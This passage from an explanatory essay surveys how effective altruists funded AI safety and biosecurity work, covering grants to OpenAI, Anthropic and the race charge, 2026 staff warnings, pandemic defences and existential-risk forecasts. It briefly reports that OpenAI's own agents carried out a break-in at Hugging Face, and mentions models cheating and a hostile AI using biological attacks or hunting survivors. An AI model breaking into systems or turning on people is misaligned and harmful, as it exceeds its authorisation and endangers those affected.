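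A person can do any of these jobs without believing all six of Carlsmith's claims. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems without predicting what AI will be able to do by 2070.

### Effective altruists and OpenAI

In October 2017, after an investigation by Beckstead, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3.75 million over three years. The grant, described as general support in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, was larger per year than the institute's entire annual budget when Open Philanthropy first reviewed the field.

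In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. If the whole sum is counted towards 2017, the grant made up about 70 per cent of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI that year. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, less than two years old, and most of its work was on making AI more capable.

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly to gain influence. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Karnofsky would join the board, visit about once a week and help oversee safety and governance. It also argues that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, which is another case of expected value reasoning.

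The same page discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties was proper, but it doesn't remove the worry that Karnofsky was judging OpenAI partly through his friends.

EA Forum users later argued about whether the grant had helped OpenAI succeed. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant, who had discussed it with Karnofsky, thought that without the money OpenAI would probably have raised funds sooner and created its for-profit company earlier. Another asked whether OpenAI would have lasted long enough without the grant to get a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. The question can't be settled, but Open Philanthropy said the money was the less important part of the deal, so the grant's success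 depends more on whether the board seat changed what OpenAI did.

### Anthropic and the charge of speeding up the race

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Dario says he is not part of effective altruism, but the news agency AFP describes his personal and professional circle as entwined with it in *Effective Altruism: the philosophy behind Silicon Valley's AI fears*. Karnofsky married Daniela. Anthropic's early investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who championed effective altruism and later went to prison for fraud.

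Critics say people who feared AI brought the danger closer by building it. An Economist editorial reprinted in the Hindustan Times, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, says effective altruists helped to start both companies because they thought people who understood the dangers should control the technology. By creating more competitors, they probably sped up its development. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) makes the charge more harshly and points to Anthropic's trillion-dollar stock market flotation.

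Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, gave the company's answer in the title of a September 2026 article, "You can't do safety from second place". The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody knows, but an invented example can illustrate it. Suppose that a careless company is certain to build superintelligence first, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, unless a careful company joins the race. The careful company would run a 10 per cent risk if it won. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work, and if that adds more than five percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, the careful company has made things worse by joining.

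There is some evidence that competition has this effect. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without them. She also gives a counterexample, in which OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. It then released the model although outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

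### Scientists and governments outside effective altruism

Bengio is among the most cited scientists alive and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He came to worry about AI through his own research. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out, and then founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build a safer kind of AI. Canada and Germany gave it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, more than Resolution had raised from Coefficient Giving.

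Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the technology behind today's AI, were among 400 scientists who called for an international AI regulator in October (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

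None of these people needs a theory about future generations, and 80,000 Hours had already argued that extinction risk matters without one. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, which means at least 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. Even if his estimate is a hundred times too high, that leaves at least 8 million expected deaths.

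Differences over ethics also seem to explain little of the public argument about whether AI is dangerous. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about existential risk. They broke 209 conclusions into premises and looked for the points where optimists and pessimists parted ways:

| Source of the disagreement | Share |
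|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% |
| Forecasts | 26% |
| Present facts | 19% |
| Values | 11% |

Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The guests on one technology podcast are a narrow sample, and the models had to infer values that the guests often left unstated. The study also concerns whether AI is dangerous, but values may matter much more in deciding whether to fund AI safety or mosquito nets.

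Longtermists, who give the far future great moral weight, may rely on the case for AI risk more than the field of AI safety relies on longtermism. Thorstad notes that many of them call AI the leading existential risk of the century, so doubts about that risk also weaken their case for putting the far future first.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while still researching careers in other fields. In April 2025 it decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) says that 80,000 Hours would do little or no research into careers unconnected with AI. The organization thought AGI might arrive soon and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were in place.

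80,000 Hours said that its values had not changed, and its stated reasons support this. It already aimed to do the most good over the long term, without favouring any cause, but it had revised its estimate of how much time was left. It admitted that other causes would become more neglected and that its new approach might not succeed. On the EA Forum, a newcomer wrote in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that the decision might be justified but the lack of transparency and consultation was worrying.

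Until January 2026 the announcement referred to "AGI by 2030". 80,000 Hours then changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It nevertheless made its policy stricter in July, when it stopped advertising senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because AI had improved faster that year than the manager of its job board expected.

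80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) says that work in the other fields is still much more tractable, but that AI's urgency and importance outweigh this. The board still lists junior jobs in those fields, which include farm animal welfare, partly in the hope that people will learn skills there and later use them on AI. 80,000 Hours did not cut listings in biosecurity or nuclear security. About 88 per cent of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI since the 2025 announcement, so the change probably lost it few users.

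On 30 November 2026 the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez went further and asked listeners to leave other causes. Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, recommends online courses such as BlueDot's for newcomers to the field. She borrows a calculation from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, which funds 80,000 Hours and some of the groups that Rodriguez recommends. If only a year is left and changing careers takes three months, waiting one month wastes 11 per cent of the nine useful months that remain. If ten years are left, the same delay wastes less than 1 per cent. The case for quickly leaving a cause such as malaria therefore depends heavily on how much time is left, which Rodriguez calls hard to forecast.

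### The staff warnings of 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports, they wrote that society might need the option to buy time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. They were asking for the option to slow down rather than for a slowdown itself.

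Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger said the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that he thought the risk from present models was low (Hindustan Times, *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*).

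Coxon's evidence was mostly about what his colleagues believed and the pressure they were under. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He had also left before any of his shares vested, so he had no stake in raising the company's value.

President Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes", and other sceptics suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger to impress investors or win favourable rules. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that independent experts are just as worried and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, but it doesn't address The Economist's complaint that people who believed the warnings built the technology anyway.

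Others blamed effective altruists. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces funding and employment links between EA and the nonprofits that helped organise the open letter. It claims that effective altruists used the letter, the break-in and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated campaign. The links may well show that campaigners knew one another and shared funders, as campaigners often do. They are not evidence that the danger is imaginary, and OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in.

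People who took the warnings seriously disagreed about what staff at AI companies should do. In October Bengio urged those who put safety first to leave the leading companies. Zabel thinks that influencing a company from inside is among the most useful things a person can do, and that how employees speak up may matter more than the rest of their work there. But employees' influence has limits. 80,000 Hours (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three people who were trying to make its models easier to monitor.

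## Biosecurity separates into its own field, 2015 to 2026

Effective altruists paid for much of the early growth of AI safety, but governments had been working on biological threats for decades. The US government was spending billions of dollars a year on biosecurity by 2012, though less than a tenth of that went to programmes with no other purpose, according to Coefficient Giving's 2014 review, *Biosecurity*. The Sloan Foundation spent $44 million on the field between 2000 and 2010 and then left it. When Open Philanthropy set up its biosecurity programme in 2015, doctors, epidemiologists and arms-control specialists were already working on biological threats. Open Philanthropy wanted more of them to think about the few outbreaks bad enough to threaten civilisation.

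### Natural limits and deliberate design

The 2014 review treated biosecurity as separate from global health. Malaria kills people in known places every year, whereas a catastrophic pandemic is unlikely but could reach everyone.

Natural diseases have killed huge numbers of people without causing human extinction. The Black Death killed over a quarter of Europe's population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, explain why extinction would be much harder to cause. A disease would have to reach remote populations, infect the few people with genetic resistance and overcome every medical response. Evolution may also make extinction less likely, because a germ that kills quickly has less time to spread. These limits are not absolute, however, as the Western Abenaki, a people of north-eastern North America, lost about 98 per cent of their population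 to diseases that Europeans brought, and disease wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island.

Someone designing a pathogen might avoid the trade-off between killing and spreading. Each of the worst properties already exists in some disease, but no known disease has all of them, and natural evolution is unlikely to combine them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think biotechnology might make that combination possible. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues that malevolent people could "out-engineer evolution".

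It is less clear that anyone would do this. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the Soviet Union had employed tens of thousands of scientists on biological weapons, in breach of the treaty that bans them. But he and Millett found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity, and a government would have little reason to want one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause extinction, but it lacked the ability. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents recorded between 1972 and 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters caused deaths, killing five people. The argument for worrying about engineered pandemics therefore depends on technology making them easier to produce.

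### The Johns Hopkins definition

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2017), in *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, defined these risks as events in which a biological agent could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector could not control even together. The agent may emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or be released deliberately. Unchecked, such an event would cause great suffering and loss of life, and lasting damage to governments, international relations, economies, social stability or global security.

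Open Philanthropy funded the Center's work on these risks, but the definition doesn't mention extinction or future generations, so a health minister could accept it without having an opinion about either. It also sets no minimum number of deaths, so COVID-19 arguably qualifies. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) uses a stricter definition, limited to events that could severely damage civilisation and might jeopardise its long-term survival, and calls COVID-19 a "warning shot".

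### The price of preventing a biological extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie were both at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when they applied Matheny's asteroid arithmetic to disease. They estimated the risk in three ways:

- **A survey.** At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05 per cent from a natural pandemic and 2 per cent from an engineered one.
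- **Laboratory research.** An earlier risk assessment had put the yearly chance that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens would start a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, and multiplied it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research is American. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be existential.
- **A power law.** In past attacks with chemical and biological weapons, each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack about three times rarer. If that pattern continues, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed one attack a year, and that a tenth of those enormous ones would end in extinction. A similar calculation for wars gave a somewhat lower figure.

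They then supposed that the world spent $250 billion on bringing health systems up to international standards and keeping them there for a century. The World Bank thought that such improvements would prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the spending would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1 per cent, because whoever designed such a pathogen would probably try to defeat medical defences. They used Matheny's figure for the years of life at stake, rounded to 10¹⁶.

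The cost per year of life is the money spent divided by the product of the risk, the years of life at stake and the fraction by which the spending reduces the risk. With the survey's risk of 2 per cent, that is $250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or 12.5 cents. The last column below shows their results with a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, which makes a year of life a century from now worth less than a hundredth of one today.

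| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per year of life | Cost with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Spending the same money against attacks that kill tens of thousands costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per year of life. If future generations count fully, even the highest of the figures above is less than a hundredth of that. With discounting, only the estimate based on the survey stays under the $100,000 per year of life that rich countries commonly accept for health care. Discounted totals still include some future people. If only the 7 billion people alive in 2017 count, at 40 years each, the cost per year of life is about $4,500 to $180,000 using the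 survey and more than $600,000 using either of the other two estimates.

So the case for spending the $250 billion depends on either counting future generations or trusting the survey, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe as subjective and unreliable. They conclude that policymakers who look only a few decades ahead should still prioritize the worst attacks over small ones. That conclusion doesn't hold at the pessimistic end of the laboratory estimate, where preventing extinction costs $16 million per year of life.

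Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects to the calculation even if every future life counts. The calculation assumes that humanity will last more than a million years if disease doesn't kill it, but something else might. If the total risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect roughly five more centuries, or 5 × 10¹² years of life instead of 10¹⁶. Thorstad also assumes that money spent now reduces the risk only in this century. The cost of saving a year of life then rises to $35,000 to $100,000 on the power law, $60,000 to $3.1 million on the laboratory estimate, and $250 to $10,000 on the survey. (Thorstad puts the survey's upper figure at $1,000, but he copied its lower probability as 0.005 instead of 0.0005.) He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, which is less than any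 of these figures.

His result depends on the risk staying high. If this century is unusually dangerous and later ones are nearly safe, humanity could still expect a million-year future, and the low prices would still hold.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's last two estimates extrapolate from the past and leave out new technology, which they consider the main source of future risk. Snyder-Beattie now puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 per cent within our lifetimes. If he is right, biosecurity work is good value by the standards of American medicine, even counting only the benefits to people already alive. But his figure is a personal judgement, like the survey results.

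### Stopping an outbreak before it starts

Most of Snyder-Beattie's budget in 2025 went to prevention. One method of prevention is for companies that sell custom-made DNA, which biologists often buy, to compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Someone with perfect instructions for making a weapon would still need physical materials, so a company can stop them by refusing the order. But a customer refused by one company may find a less careful one. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) therefore invites campaigns for comprehensive, enforceable screening laws in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere.

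Governments can also regulate the research itself. Some scientists have made viruses more transmissible or more deadly to learn which natural strains are a threat, and an accident could release these viruses. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management* proposes an international body to register the highest-security laboratories and oversee extremely risky research. The existing institutions are small. In 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three and a budget of less than $1 million a year, while the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had about $77 million. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an established security organisation, announced a $1.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy for work that included strengthening the Convention. Jaime Yassif, who had worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy,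 joined NTI to carry out the work.

### Masks, clean air and sequencing

Snyder-Beattie's 2025 essay *The Four Pillars* sets out what to do if prevention fails. Defenders cannot prepare a vaccine for every weapon an enemy might invent. But any pathogen has to enter the body, and one that causes a catastrophe has to spread widely, so he looks for defences that work against any pathogen. These defences are meant to keep society running until scientists develop vaccines or drugs, which are his fourth pillar.

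His favourite piece of equipment is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask that costs up to about $50 and filters out roughly 99 per cent of particles. If the mask also filters exhaled air, only about 1 particle in 10,000 passes between two people who are both wearing one. He thinks that might stop any airborne disease from spreading between people. Enough masks for the workers who run power plants, water systems and hospitals could prevent a general collapse while everybody else stayed at home.

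He estimates that the United States could stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, so the plan depends on prices falling well below $50. Some overseas manufacturers say they can make one for less than $5. The plan also depends on people wearing the respirators properly, which he expects them to do if infection means almost certain death.

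People have to take masks off to eat and sleep, so the second pillar is cleaner indoor air. Filters remove germs from a room, and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, can kill germs while people are present. Snyder-Beattie also wants researchers to test disinfectant vapours, such as the glycols used in theatrical fog machines, and ways for households to improvise filters from ordinary materials. He describes home-made clean rooms as speculative.

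Masks are no use if nobody knows there is an outbreak. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater, including from germs nobody was looking for, and watch for unfamiliar sequences that become more common. Snyder-Beattie wants to detect any new pathogen when about 0.1 per cent of people have caught it. If infections double every three days, that leaves roughly a month before most of the world is infected. He thinks a first version of such a system would cost less than $100 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit SecureBio $3.43 million to expand its sequencing (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio*).

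By 2026 Coefficient Giving listed sequencing and far-UVC outside its core priorities, though it would still consider exceptional proposals. Masks, air filters and disinfectant vapours remained core priorities. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, invited new work on sequencing in its *Request for Proposals* in summer 2026.

### What COVID-19 changed

COVID-19 showed that a pandemic could stop ordinary life everywhere at once. *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on why states have a moral duty to reduce such risks, cites an estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 and blames poor international coordination for some of the harm.

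The pandemic had less effect on policy than campaigners hoped. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a Founders Pledge guide for donors, says the pandemic "was not the wake-up call it could have been". The policymakers interviewed for the guide all thought society was unprepared for the next pandemic, whether natural or engineered.

Snyder-Beattie points out that the US national stockpile had too few disposable masks to cover essential workers and that many masks in private stockpiles had expired, whereas an elastomeric respirator keeps for up to 20 years. He also thinks COVID-19 was deadly enough to kill millions but too mild for people to accept drastic measures. He argues that a worse disease might have been easier to contain, as SARS was in 2003. SARS is an imperfect comparison, because people with it mostly became infectious after they fell ill, which made them easier to find and isolate.

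The argument over where the virus came from also made laboratory safety a political dispute. The Combating Terrorism Center's article leaves open whether the virus spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and says there may never be a credible international investigation. It argues for oversight either way, because dangerous viruses have escaped from other laboratories.

### Mirror life

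Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would have left-handed DNA and right-handed proteins. Nobody has made one, but several laboratories thought it was an exciting project, and the US National Science Foundation put about $4 million into exploring it.

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. The immune systems of humans and many animals and plants have evolved to recognise molecules of the usual handedness, so they might fail to detect or destroy one. The bacterium could persist in soil and dust, and people might catch it from their surroundings as well as from one another. Snyder-Beattie compares the result to the whole world living without a working immune system.

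*Moderately Skeptical of Risks of Mirror Biology*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that the scientists' report on mirror life concerns certain bacteria, not mirror viruses, which could not use the cells of ordinary hosts. A mirror bacterium would also find less to eat than its rivals and adapt more slowly. Snyder-Beattie thinks the chance that a release would be catastrophic is above 10 per cent, but doubts that it is above 80 per cent.

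Most of the scientists who had wanted to build mirror bacteria now oppose doing so. Snyder-Beattie guesses that this taboo has cut the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria by a factor of two to four, from 1 or 2 per cent to perhaps 0.25 per cent. His figures imply a range of 0.25 to 1 per cent, so 0.25 is the most optimistic result. AI companies have shown no such restraint, but they have a stronger financial motive, since nobody was about to earn billions from mirror bacteria.

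The scientists still have to decide where to stop research on mirror life. Most mirror proteins are harmless, but if laboratories learned to make all the parts of a mirror cell, a reckless person would have little left to do to make a whole one. Some scientists think a whole organism would cost about $500 million today, far beyond any terrorist group's budget, and the taboo against making one would matter more if that price fell.

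### AI and biological weapons

Coefficient Giving expected to give more than $100 million for biosecurity in 2026. When it called for proposals in April, it said it wanted to "spend more and spend faster" because advances in AI and biotechnology were making the problem more urgent. AI could help people without expertise develop weapons, and AI systems might themselves eventually use biotechnology against humans.

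Sceptics of the first fear reasonably object that biology requires manual skill, and that a chatbot, however much textbook knowledge it has, cannot give a beginner the skill to handle a failed experiment. In an interview that Robert Wiblin posted for 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange discusses a test of whether AI can help with this practical work. The questions are about problems in the laboratory and often include a picture. High scores would weaken the objection, but answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying one out.

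*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found it new, often speculative and sometimes weak in its methods. It concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. The warning in the 2026 International AI Safety Report suggests that this conclusion is now out of date. But Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says experts still disagree, partly because nobody has yet carried out a real attack with AI's help.

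Coefficient Giving's call is mostly meant to produce better evidence and test the defences. The organisation asks for trials of whether AI can help both experts and novices, with results clear enough that a bad one would force somebody to act. It also wants outsiders to test the safeguards of leading AI companies regularly. A company can make its own chatbot refuse dangerous requests, but it cannot supervise a model that people have downloaded and altered, so Coefficient Giving also asks how quickly freely available models are catching up on these abilities.

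Masks and DNA screening would also help against a hostile AI system. Snyder-Beattie suggests that such a system would have less reason to attempt or threaten a biological attack if the attack were likely to fail. He chose biosecurity over AI, even though AI may be the greater danger, because he thinks fewer than 100 people worldwide work full-time on strategies for the worst biological scenarios.

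### Secrecy and the older professions

Biosecurity researchers often cannot say in public exactly what they fear. They use the term "information hazard" for true information that could help someone do harm, and a detailed account of how a pandemic might end humanity could be one. Founders Pledge asked reviewers to check its guide for such material before publication. AI safety researchers also withhold some information, but they can usually publish how a model cheated without helping anyone build a weapon.

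This secrecy makes the risk estimates hard to check. In *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, Thorstad complains that he has had trouble getting effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat is supposed to be. He thinks their usual estimates, between 1 and 3.3 per cent by 2100, are a bit too high, and notes that many biosecurity and public health experts doubt that the near-term existential risk is high. The experts' doubts deserve weight, although some of these experts may not have seen the evidence that worries others. General defences such as masks partly avoid the problem, because people can judge whether a mask works without knowing which pathogen it is for.

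Because the field already had experts, effective altruists' money could also pull them away from other work. Lentzos (2019) argued in *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* that Open Philanthropy's grants were absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity, even though global catastrophes are among the least likely biological threats. In the EA Forum's discussion of her column, one participant wanted to see the case made in terms of expected value and the long-term future, which doesn't answer her point about capacity. Governments spent far more than Open Philanthropy on ordinary threats, but experienced researchers are harder to replace than money.

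Doctors and officials don't need utilitarian arguments to want fewer pandemics, especially after COVID-19 killed about 15 million people. Ethics matters more when they have to divide a budget between likely outbreaks and the worst imaginable ones. Even then, someone who counts only people now alive might give priority to the worst ones. If attacks that kill ten times as many people are only three times rarer, they account for about three times as many expected deaths. But the recorded attacks killed at most a few thousand people, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for attacks that would kill billions.

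## Nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards, and how the risks were ranked

Nuclear war, climate change and asteroids worried people long before engineered pandemics or superintelligent machines did, yet effective altruists have given much less money to work on them. One reason is that other donors were already funding this work, which is why Open Philanthropy passed over nuclear weapons and climate change in 2014. Effective altruists also tend to believe that these disasters would probably leave enough people alive to rebuild, a belief that Toby Ord quantified in 2020.

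### Ord's estimates

Ord's book *The Precipice* includes a table of his best guesses at the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. 80,000 Hours reproduces it. From the likeliest cause to the least likely, his figures are:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
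| Human-made dangers of other kinds | 1 in 50 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion |
| **Natural dangers together, without pandemics** | **1 in 10,000** |
| **Human-made dangers and pandemics together** | **1 in 6** |
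| **Everything** | **1 in 6** |

The estimates for natural risks rest on physical records, such as craters and past eruptions, and on the fact that humanity has survived these dangers for about 2,000 centuries. There is no such record for AI or engineered viruses, so Ord read the research and judged how likely each outcome was. He broke down his 10 per cent estimate for AI in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

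To get through the century, humanity has to escape every danger in the table. If the dangers are independent, the chances of escaping each one multiply to about 82 per cent, which leaves a risk close to Ord's total of 1 in 6. He assumed that people would start to take the dangers more seriously, and would otherwise put the total at about 1 in 3. He warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an EA Forum post, discusses whether even that range understates his uncertainty.

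Others estimated the same dangers very differently. MacAskill put the risk of extinction this century at around 1 per cent. Fodor (2020) argued that Ord dramatically overestimated the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. He put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 200,000, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from AI.

The ranking matters a great deal to donors who want to reduce existential risk. If AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, they should fund work on preventing nuclear war only if a dollar would remove at least a hundred times as large a share of the nuclear risk as of the AI risk.

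### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held a tournament that tried to produce better estimates by getting people who disagreed to argue with one another. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the results. The 169 participants included 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or related subjects. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions that were settled within two years.

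From June to October the participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams that debated the questions and wrote up their reasons. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar explains that because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate guesses about other participants' forecasts.

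The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the disease figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* In every row except the last, "experts" means specialists in that subject. Ord's figures cover the period to 2120 and include existential catastrophes that leave people alive.

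| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

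Both groups agreed with Ord that AI was the most likely cause of extinction, but they thought it only about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to end humanity, whereas Ord's ratio was a hundred. The nuclear experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear weapons than Ord was, although they were forecasting a narrower outcome.

The superforecasters' ranking also depends on what counts as a disaster. They thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but much less likely to kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of 8 billion people, the superforecasters' figures imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If such catastrophes kill a fifth instead,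 the expected deaths from nuclear weapons are higher than those from AI. These forecasts therefore give a strong reason to put AI first to someone who counts all the people who might live later, but no clear reason to someone who counts only people now alive. The experts' forecasts put AI first whether or not future people are counted.

Both groups of participants would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. But when the organisers asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks, the superforecasters' final answer gave the most to nuclear weapons. They seem to have thought AI was a smaller problem than nuclear weapons overall, but more neglected because less money was already being spent on it.

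### What the forecasts are worth

About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts' estimates partly reflect opinion inside the movement. The two groups differed most on extinction from engineered pathogens, where their estimates were a factor of 100 apart. Only seven of the 14 biology experts who started answered that question at the end, and more than half of the 14 were graduate students. The organisers also kept the question out of the team debates, in case discussing it gave someone harmful ideas.

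Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, since they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. A simpler explanation is that the debate was too superficial. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

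The institute tested the second explanation by bringing together 22 people with opposite views on AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still did not converge, according to the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since their estimates were closer over the next thousand years. For that period, the sceptics put the chance of an AI disaster, which might mean extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent.

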